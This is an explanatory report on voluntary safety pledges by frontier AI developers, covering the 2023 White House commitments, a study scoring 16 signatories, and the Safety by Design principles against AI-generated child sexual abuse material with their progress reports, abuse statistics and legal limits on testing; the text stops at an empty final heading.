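# Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers on youth safety, cyber and biological misuse, and model testing

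## What a voluntary commitment is and how to judge one

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have signed a series of pledges, most of them at a government's invitation. They have promised to protect children, to keep their models from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to test models before public release. Nobody can enforce the pledges themselves, but legislators in California and the European Union have put some of the same duties into binding rules, so a pledge's wording can still matter after companies sign it.

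### Who signs, and what they sign

Most signatories are frontier developers: companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes these models as able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents, which are programs that use digital tools on their own. The group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and few others. When the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was written, its drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under EU law, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters thought this threshold was reasonable while only a handful of models had crossed it, but doubted that it would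 suit the future. Because the group is so small, a pledge is quick to arrange, but a single refusal leaves a large gap.

A pledge differs from a contract in that nobody has given anything in exchange for it. If a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue, but usually no one can sue a company just for breaking a pledge. A technical standard is a standards body's detailed specification of how to do or measure something. Companies adopt most standards voluntarily too, but few pledges are exact enough to check the way an engineer can check a product against a standard.

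A code of practice backed by law is closer to regulation. No company has to sign the EU code, but the duties it covers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to the European Commission (2025), providers of the most advanced models can rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must comply some other way. A statute applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they sign anything, and a court or regulator can punish a breach.

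In their first pledge, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, the companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, President Trump called a new accord with six companies "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

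### Why these four subjects

Harm to young users is already widespread, and parents, teachers and police see it directly. Its forms have little in common technically. Offenders use image models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM, a term that includes material made or altered with AI), while a teenager may come to harm through months of conversation with an ordinary chatbot. The 2023 pledge addressed the subject only with the words "protecting children" in a list of general aims. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, pointed out that a company could act on those words by stopping its model from generating abuse material or by monitoring how young children use it, and that these protect children in very different senses. Outsiders can test some promises easily. To see how a chatbot treats a 13-year-old, a researcher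 needs little more than an account that gives that age.

Cyber misuse is harder to separate from legitimate work. A model that can find a flaw in a program is as useful to an engineer patching it as to an intruder exploiting it. The 2023 signatories acknowledged that cyber capabilities could have defensive uses and might belong in a product. A promise to remove the capability would also hurt defenders, so a lot depends on who gets access and what the company watches for. Victims notice many attacks, though sometimes late. According to Duball, the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, set off the safety push of autumn 2026 and led to a class action against OpenAI.

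Counting cases reveals little about the risk of biological misuse, because a catastrophe would be rare and the first one could be terrible. Developers instead estimate uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with what that person could do without it. The estimate depends on the baseline they choose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Some of the evidence also has to stay private, because a full account of what a model got right about a pathogen could help an attacker.

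Developers describe how they handle biological and cyber misuse in a safety framework, a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, filters, account checks, restricted access and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

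Developers also make pledges about testing because it provides evidence about every other subject of their pledges. In pre-release testing, the company or an outsider evaluates a model before the public can use it. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output or behaviour so that the company can fix the fault. In an external audit, an outside body checks whether a company does what it has promised. An audit is needed because a model may pass every test while its developer ignores its own framework.

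Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also test frontier models. The public sees only part of governments' work on these models. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes that framework as voluntary too.

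### Why companies sign and governments ask

In public, companies mostly talk about trust. At the White House in September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A pledge may also prevent a law. Duball calls the September accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. But this tactic can fail, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was already considering whether to make the same accord legally binding.

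A company that spends extra weeks on testing gives its competitors time to get ahead, but it loses less ground if all the leading developers promise the same tests. After the September meeting, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of developers "moving together as one". This reasoning holds only while each company can see that the others are keeping their word. A developer that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has an incentive to do the same, and a pledge that nobody verifies does little to remove that suspicion. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet and society, said in remarks quoted by Duball that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

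Governments also press companies to sign. Emmanuel Macron called for bans on AI that endangers children on the eve of a charter on the subject (*Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants*, Journal du Net, 2026). A company that declined to sign would have strengthened the case for a ban. Signing is easiest when a company already does what it promises. Partly for that reason, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did to meet each commitment six months after signing, so that readers can tell whether the pledge changed anything.

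Governments favor voluntary commitments partly because they can obtain a pledge in weeks, while a statute may take years and then fail. They also lack the companies' access and expertise; Trump told reporters how hard it was for outsiders to get into such complex models. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and use one approach across several countries. But the same freedom lets a company sign and do nothing, do only half of what it pledged, or act in ways no one can verify, and the public may mistake the signature for progress.

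### Five questions to put to a pledge

How much a pledge is worth depends largely on the answers to five questions.

1. What exactly does the company promise? Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of the researchers separately scored 16 companies on them. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores, and ambiguous wording was a core source of the disagreement. The remedy they propose is to specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.
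2. Which companies and models does the promise cover? The White House text, as revised in September 2023, applies only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model at the time. A weaker, cheaper model falls outside it, however many people use it.
3. Who can check? It may be the company's own staff, an auditor, a government institute or anyone with an internet connection. In 2023 the companies promised to publish only part of the evidence, so an outsider who finds none often cannot tell a breach from mere silence.
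4. What follows a breach? The pledge itself carries no penalty, but bad publicity, the loss of a government's goodwill or a lawsuit may follow, and some promises invite these more than others.
5. How easily can the company change the promise? All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for their own revision. That is sensible while the science is young. It also lets a company relax a threshold just as its newest model reaches it, unless the company has to give notice, publish its reasons or get someone else's approval.

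Two promises from late 2026 show how these questions apply. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which governments and companies signed on 9 November, commits developers to support evaluation by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

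Under the Paris wording, only the company decides what is appropriate, and the text also qualifies the support as "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let in an outside evaluator could continue as before and cite the text in its defence. No conduct clearly breaks this promise, so even a thorough investigation could not establish a breach. The auditor promise leaves much less room for interpretation, because each company either will or will not have an external auditor on 1 January 2027.

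It is also clearer who the auditor promise covers. It applies to SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic by name, while the Paris text does not define a frontier model. A reporter can check the auditor promise by asking each company for the auditor's name and the date of the engagement, and a refusal to answer would itself be informative. No equivalent question would check a promise to test "where appropriate". Neither promise carries a penalty. A company can reinterpret "appropriate" from one model to the next without telling anyone, but if it abandons the auditor deadline, people who know the date can notice.

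A promise can do well on all these criteria and still achieve little. Stan notes that the audit commitment sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and a company could keep it by hiring an auditor on New Year's Eve for a narrow task. The audit's value will depend on who the auditor is, what the company lets it see and who reads the result.

### How an unenforceable promise can have legal effect

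A pledge is a public statement, and in many countries a business can face penalties for misleading the public. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has long brought such cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers, citing tests it never ran, could face a deception claim.

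A broken promise alone may not be enough to prove deception. A company that sincerely planned to hire an auditor and failed can argue that its plans changed. The case against it is far stronger if it tells customers that it has an auditor when it has none, because it has then misstated a fact. Vague wording protects the company here too, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer lied about testing "where appropriate". Company lawyers therefore have a reason to use vague wording in the promises that outsiders most want to check.

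Someone also has to bring the case. Duball observed that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors did not include the FTC. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can often sue under state consumer laws, and a few recent statutes directly penalize false safety statements. Public companies face a further risk because securities law forbids misleading investors about material facts. A court hearing a negligence claim might treat a widely signed pledge as evidence of the care a reasonable developer takes, though a company could reply that it had promised more than the law requires.

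### The main pledges by date

- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments, with further signatories in September 2023 and July 2024
- April 2024: Safety by Design commitments on CSAM
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- August 2024: first testing agreements between US developers and the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI
- September 2024: White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse
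- July 2025: EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- 29 September 2026: White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities
- 9 November 2026: Paris Declaration on AI safety and security
- 10 November 2026: Paris children's charter, in full the Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026)
- 4 December 2026: Dumfries House Principles, the subject of the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026)

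## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

Seven companies signed the first White House pledge on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, which made 16. Several of the later signatories were hardly frontier developers. Nvidia mainly sells chips, for instance, and Palantir mainly sells data-analysis software. They still took on essentially the same eight commitments as OpenAI. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

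1. red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns;
2. share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images through watermarks or provenance data, which record where a file came from;
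6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of major new models;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

### What the wording required

The red-teaming commitment contains nearly everything the companies promised about biological and cyber misuse. They agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas. For biological, chemical and radiological risks, testers would examine how a model could make it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon. For cyber risks, they would examine whether it could help someone discover a vulnerability, exploit it or use it in an operation. The other three areas were a model's use of tools and physical systems, its ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as discrimination.

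The companies promised to test their models, but they set no level of danger that would stop a release and did not say what they would do with a bad result. A developer could discover that its new model gave real help to a novice trying to make a pathogen, release the model anyway, and still have kept the first commitment. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 tried to fill this gap. The companies also did not promise to publish everything they found. In its preamble, the White House spoke of a duty to make the results of risk assessments public, but in the sixth commitment the companies agreed to report tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as it was responsible to do so, which each company judges for itself.

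The companies briefly mention protecting children in the seventh commitment, where they only "commit generally" to it. The preamble also includes the phrase "shielding children from harm", but the companies never name an age group, product or type of harm.

Commitments that mention particular models cover only some of them, and the rule for which ones changed between July and September. The July signatories limited these commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore covered none of the systems already in use. It was also unclear whether the frontier would move. If it stayed where it was in July 2023, almost every leading model of the following years would be in scope. If it rose with each new release, a company in second place could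 keep releasing capable models without having to red-team any of them.

The September text compares each new model with the signatory's own best one, so it covers companies behind the leaders much better. Stability AI would have to test its next flagship even if a rival already had a stronger model. But the White House also softened the language, so that companies had to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company whose model drafts sales emails could decide that biological risk was irrelevant and ignore it, and outsiders might not know it had done so.

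The signatories only "intend" to keep the pledge in effect until regulation replaces it, and they did not say whose regulations would count, or whether a law on model reports would also release them from the promise on watermarks. Still, the clause shows that the pledge was meant to precede government regulation. The White House described it in July as a first step towards binding obligations, and in September as a bridge to government action. The law firm DWT wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the government might later use the commitments as a framework for its own rules.

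### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

The Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the AP that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

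Outsiders had to ask the companies whether they had kept their commitments. A year later, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories for MIT Technology Review, and six replied. She found more evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than of information sharing and public reporting. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, was still writing to Amazon's press office to request a statement on the company's progress.

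Wang and colleagues posted the first comprehensive assessment in August 2025 and revised it in September. They based each of their 30 indicators on an excerpt from the text of the commitments, with two to seven indicators per commitment. For example, they drew four indicators from the only sentence that mentions children: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company's score is the share of the 30 indicators it meets.

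Every indicator has the same weight, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting accounts for seven points, watermarking for four and red-teaming for three. A reader who cares mainly about biological weapons would weight the commitments very differently. When the researchers weight all eight commitments equally, the average company scores 49% instead of 52%.

Wang and colleagues used only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. They collected model reports, policies and blog posts by hand, used an AI search service to find more, and judged each company on its flagship model. They gave a company a zero if they found nothing or if what they found fell short of their criteria.

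Google's score shows how this worked in practice.

| Commitment | Indicators | Google's points | Average of the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 3 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 23% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 1 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 4 | 55% |
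| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| All commitments | 30 | 23 | 52% |

On red-teaming, Google earned points for its internal red team and its work with outside testers. It missed the point for covering every risk area because its Gemini technical report discussed biological and chemical threats but not the effects of tool use. On information sharing, it earned three points for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association) and a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. It missed the point for sharing with government because it described no lasting channel for passing on non-public information.

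Google showed that it restricts access to sensitive systems to staff who need it, which earned one point for the security of model weights, but the researchers found nothing on how it secures Gemini's weights or detects insider threats. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covers generative AI and earned one point of two. Google received all four points for watermarking, largely because of its SynthID tool. It lost one point in public reporting because it described outside tests of Gemini without giving the results. It met all four indicators on societal risks, and under the last commitment it missed only the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which no company met. With two points on the first commitment and three on the second, Google scored 23 out of 30, or 76.7%.

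One of the lost points is open to dispute. In the fourth commitment, the companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes *or* to include AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Google did the second, which fulfilled the pledge, but it got only half marks because the rubric has a separate point for each option. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two. Under the pledge's wording, half the signatories kept the fourth commitment in full, which is a better result than the 34% average suggests.

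### How the companies scored

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43% and Scale AI 40%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple was last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. These figures come from the table of individual indicators. A few differ in the paper's main text, with Microsoft at 83% and Palantir at 37%, so small gaps between companies mean little.

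The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 42.5%. Both groups had had at least 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group scored higher because the commitments fitted its business better. They also report an average of 74.4% for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, against 39.0% for the other ten companies. This is nearly the same finding, because the forum's members were the July signatories minus Inflection, which scored no better than a typical September signatory. Signing early probably mattered less than being a large developer that already published long reports on its models. Companies also received two points for forum membership itself, which counted as proof of information sharing.

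Security of model weights had the lowest average score. The published summary gives 17%, but the table gives 23% because Palantir, which does not develop frontier models, receives all three points there by default. Among the companies that do develop them, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest, with two points each. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Meta said it intended to have one but gave no evidence of one, and received no points.

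The score for information sharing was higher, at 53%, but every company earned a point just for belonging to the AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements that gave the institute access to new models before and after release.

The highest average, 92% for watermarking, is partly due to eight companies receiving all four points by default because their flagship models produce neither images nor sound. Companies that do make image or sound models averaged 84%. Default points matter most for Palantir, which received seven of its 14 points for commitments that did not apply to it.

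The red-teaming indicator is a poor guide to whether companies tested for biological and cyber risks, because it required them to show testing for every risk area in the first commitment. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did. Microsoft missed it because its testing framework did not cover self-replication, which has no bearing on whether it tested for help with cyberattacks. The indicator on reporting safety evaluations is more useful. To meet it, a company had to publish tests for severe dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons or harm to children, and results on toxic language alone were not enough. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI met this standard. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety evaluations of their flagship models, but these included no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

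Only one of the study's 30 indicators covered child protection, and it concerned only sexual exploitation. A company passed if it worked against child sexual abuse material with organisations such as Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, or if it took comparable steps in its own services. Eleven companies passed, and Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Scale AI did not. The rubric did not cover how chatbots talk to teenagers, so a company could earn the point even if its chatbot seriously harmed them. Meta earned it for its partnerships, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

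### Disclosure and conduct

Scores in this study measure what a company has chosen to publish, and it may do more or less than it discloses. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received a zero for internal red-teaming because it did not say whether they covered misuse and national security, though it may have tested for both. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where a careful company has good reason not to disclose its defences. The average of 23% therefore does not show whether the weights of leading models were safe in 2024. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness here could weaken security, but they note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

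Scores that are too high are harder to spot. The researchers took companies' statements as evidence and could not inspect servers or interview staff, so a company that publishes a long, well-written model report has an advantage over one that does the same work but describes it badly. Some of the evidence was also thin. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge of 2023, although the signatories had promised outside testing for all major releases within scope.

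The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anything, because it does not compare the signatories' practices with what they were doing before July 2023, or with those of similar companies that never signed. Some of the credited work is older than the pledge. Salesforce earned its point on child protection for belonging to a task force, based on a document that Thorn published in 2019, and two of Meta's points rest on company posts from 2022. Every signatory met the indicator on reporting capabilities, but companies have to describe what their models can do to attract customers, with or without a pledge.

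More narrowly, the study shows that a year and a half after the first signatures, a determined team with hundreds of documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Some companies also claimed more than they could support. Meta, for instance, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting.

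Besides precise goals and a public report after six months, Wang and colleagues propose that each pledge fit the company making it. It makes little sense to ask a firm that trains no large models to guard their weights, and uniform wording of this kind let Palantir earn credit for doing nothing. A government could write separate promises for each company, or for each layer of the industry, such as model developers and the platforms that distribute their output. The researchers cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms. They also suggest moving the technical detail into an appendix, so that the main text stays readable and the pledge can still be checked.

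### After January 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The revocation did not cancel the 2023 commitments, which the companies had made themselves, separately from the order. The Biden administration had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but after January 2025 nobody in government had taken on that role. The documents remain on an archive site under a banner that describes them as historical material.

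In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website. These included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, while the promises on image-based sexual abuse stayed up. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

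Anthropic had been among the more open signatories. In November 2024 it published an overview of how it was meeting its pledges (Anthropic, 2024), and the researchers singled out its tracking page as a practice other companies could copy. The company still maintains a tracking page, *Voluntary Commitments*, which it last updated in July 2026. But for a while in 2025, readers could not tell from the website alone whether Anthropic had dropped a promise or only reorganized a page, and the pledge did not require the company to explain.

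By their own terms, the 2023 commitments probably remain in effect in the United States, because no federal law covers the same issues. But the clause on duration names no country, so a company that wanted to end its commitments could argue that newer rules in California and the European Union already cover those issues. Of the six companies in Trump's September 2026 accord, all but SpaceX had also signed the 2023 commitments. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its voluntary steps into law.

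## Pledges against AI-generated child sexual abuse material

In April 2024, many of the 2023 White House signatories signed the Safety by Design principles, a much more specific pledge on protecting children. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, published the principles. Thorn (2024) announced nine signatories: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon also signed, and Invoke joined in July. Some of the companies helped write the paper that sets out their duties, according to Thorn's *Generative AI Principles*.

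Three of the eleven are small specialists. Civitai runs a site where people share image models, Invoke sells image-generation software, and Metaphysic makes visual effects for film studios. Their membership matters because offenders often use small open models, which anyone can download and alter. As of November 2024, the most popular base model on dark-web forums devoted to child abuse was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator. Developers that made pledges after its release cannot recall the copies people already have.

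### What the companies promised

*Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), contains the full text of the principles. They cover developing, deploying and maintaining a model.

During development, the companies promise to detect and remove CSAM in their training data and to report confirmed material to the authorities. A model trained without CSAM may still be able to produce it by combining what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children, so the companies also promise to address the risk of training on both. They agree to test models throughout development for the ability to produce CSAM, "within the bounds of law", and to use the results in further training. They also promise to develop ways of recognising AI-generated images, so that police searching for a child in danger can tell which pictures are synthetic.

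At deployment, signatories promise to assess their own models and add safeguards before hosting them. The 2023 pledge required only the assessment. For models that other people upload, they promise only to minimise hosting those that generate abuse material. They also agree to combat abusive prompts and outputs, to let users report problems and to "endeavor" to describe child-safety measures in each model's documentation.

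Once a model is in use, the companies promise to remove CSAM from their platforms. They also promise to remove models built to produce CSAM from their platforms and search results, along with services that "nudify" children by turning ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Finally, they commit to research on new forms of abuse.

Outsiders could check whether companies keep some of these promises, for example by seeing whether a search engine still lists a nudifying site. Other promises are looser. For instance, the companies commit to measures "such as considering" watermarks. Meta (2024) added that it would apply the principles "as appropriate". No signatory accepted a deadline or a maximum failure rate.

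In September 2024, the White House announced related pledges on image-based sexual abuse, which includes sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly. All except Common Crawl, which collects web pages and does not sell models, also promised to stress-test their models and, when appropriate, remove nude images from training data.

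### What the companies have reported

Signatories also agreed to publish their progress. Thorn recommended a report every three months, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic accepted that schedule, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. The others chose annual reports. The first annual report came out in October 2025 and covers the year to April 2025.

| Company | Main figures it gave Thorn | Main gap Thorn listed |
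|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 859 uploads of CSAM found and reported; all models tested | No analysis published |
| Civitai | 338,292 prohibited prompts; 191 generated images reported; 258 models built to make CSAM removed | No testing of uploaded models before hosting |
| Google | Over 600 uploads reported in 2024; over 700,000 model responses evaluated | No analysis published |
| Invoke | 3,302 prohibited prompts, all reported | No scanning of uploaded or generated images |
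| Meta | None | No analysis published |
| Metaphysic | No CSAM found | No consistent red-teaming |
| Mistral AI | No CSAM found in uploads | No scanning of outputs for CSAM |
| OpenAI | None | No analysis published |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Links to their own reports | No analysis published |

Thorn did not audit any of these figures, and some are less informative than they appear. Mistral AI said it had checked 100% of its datasets for CSAM, but Portnoff and Simpson point out that it used a general nudity filter. Such a filter can miss a clothed child in a sexualised pose or poor-quality abuse footage. Mistral AI's zero for uploads is also hard to interpret, because the company had stopped using Thorn's tool for matching uploads against known abuse images and would not say how well its own classifiers work.

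Thorn compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed to the comparison. As a result, the report lists gaps for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI but none for the largest signatories. Readers cannot tell whether Google or Meta has no gaps or did not take part, and Civitai looks worse than companies that disclosed far less. Thorn is also not fully independent, since it sells detection software to the industry and OpenAI uses it.

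Reporting has since declined. In October 2024 Civitai and Metaphysic both reported no progress since July, citing other priorities, and Metaphysic reported none again in January 2025. Thorn (2025) then replaced the quarterly reports with annual ones for companies "who choose to participate". It does not appear to have published a second annual report, for the year to April 2026. No company has announced that it is leaving, and some are still active on their own. OpenAI, for example, released a CSAM detection tool and guidance for developers in November 2026 (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). But without a joint report, signatories are much harder to compare.

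Several makers of image generators never signed, including Midjourney, Black Forest Labs and xAI. Their absence also weakens the promises of signatories such as Mistral AI, which gets its image generation from Black Forest Labs. Thorn noted that it had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to keep its models from producing CSAM.

### More abuse or better detection

US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC counted about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In 2025 the total passed one million, but Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned data gathered for AI training. Most of the increase therefore comes from one company checking its training data, in line with the principles, and is weak evidence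 of how many new images offenders generated. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) still describes AI-generated material as a small share of all CSAM.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has its own analysts assess each image, so its numbers are smaller and more reliable. In 2025 it recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery, up 154% from 193 in 2024 (IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*). But one report can contain a single picture or thousands, and the number of images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029 (IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026)).

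Within that total, videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*. By implication, still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500 in 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF then assessed 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The widely quoted 40% increase therefore compares six months with an unusually low full year, though the pace had nearly doubled even compared with 2024.

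Invoke had reported 73 prohibited prompts by October 2024 and a total of 2,822 by January 2025, after it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own. Users may have submitted more of these prompts in those months, but the new tool probably also caught prompts that the old one missed, and Invoke said it preferred false alarms to missed cases.

Other evidence points to a real increase. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos it found in 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos, and more searching alone would not obviously produce that difference. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get explicit images of themselves taken down, had received more reports of faked or manipulated pictures by early October 2026 than in all of 2025. Children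 make these reports themselves, so the reports do not depend on a company's scanners, but children must know that the service exists.

None of these counts can show whether the principles work, because signatories report more cases when they search more or improve their detection.

### The legal barrier to testing

The companies promised to test whether their models can produce CSAM, but the most direct test, trying to generate it, may be a crime. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating or attempting to create CSAM, even to test or train a safety system. On that reading, a tester could be at legal risk even if the model refuses the request. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists "legal ambiguity with red teaming for images/videos" among the main obstacles to assessing models. Many other countries also punish producing such images, whatever the purpose.

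Developers therefore test indirectly. They can check whether a chatbot refuses text requests, whether a filter recognises a prohibited prompt before the model generates an image, or whether the training data contained dangerous combinations. Meta evaluates its models for what it calls "CSAM-adjacent" violations. Google says it wrote more than 19,000 adversarial prompts covering text, images, video and audio, and that it tests only as far as the law allows.

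Indirect tests can show that an image model produces adult nudity and that it produces realistic images of children, but not whether it will combine the two, which is the greatest risk, or whether its safeguards would stop a determined user. A cautious developer can assume the worst and remove all nudity from the training data, but one that wants to keep legitimate adult content has to estimate a risk that the law forbids it to measure directly. Outside testers face the same legal limits and have fewer resources, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) calls for partnerships with governments that would let them test lawfully.

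In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the IWF, to test whether models can generate CSAM. The same bill created an offence of adapting or distributing AI models designed to produce CSAM, with up to five years in prison, and by October 2026 bdnews24.com described that offence as law. The testing exemption protects only people whom ministers have authorised, under conditions set in regulations, so passing the bill does not by itself authorise any testing.

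Authorised testers will also need an agreed method. Thorn has worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a protocol that extends the Safety by Design principles, partly so that third parties can audit companies against them. In September 2025 a working group of the engineering body IEEE voted to ballot a draft standard based on the principles.

### Grok and the companies that never signed

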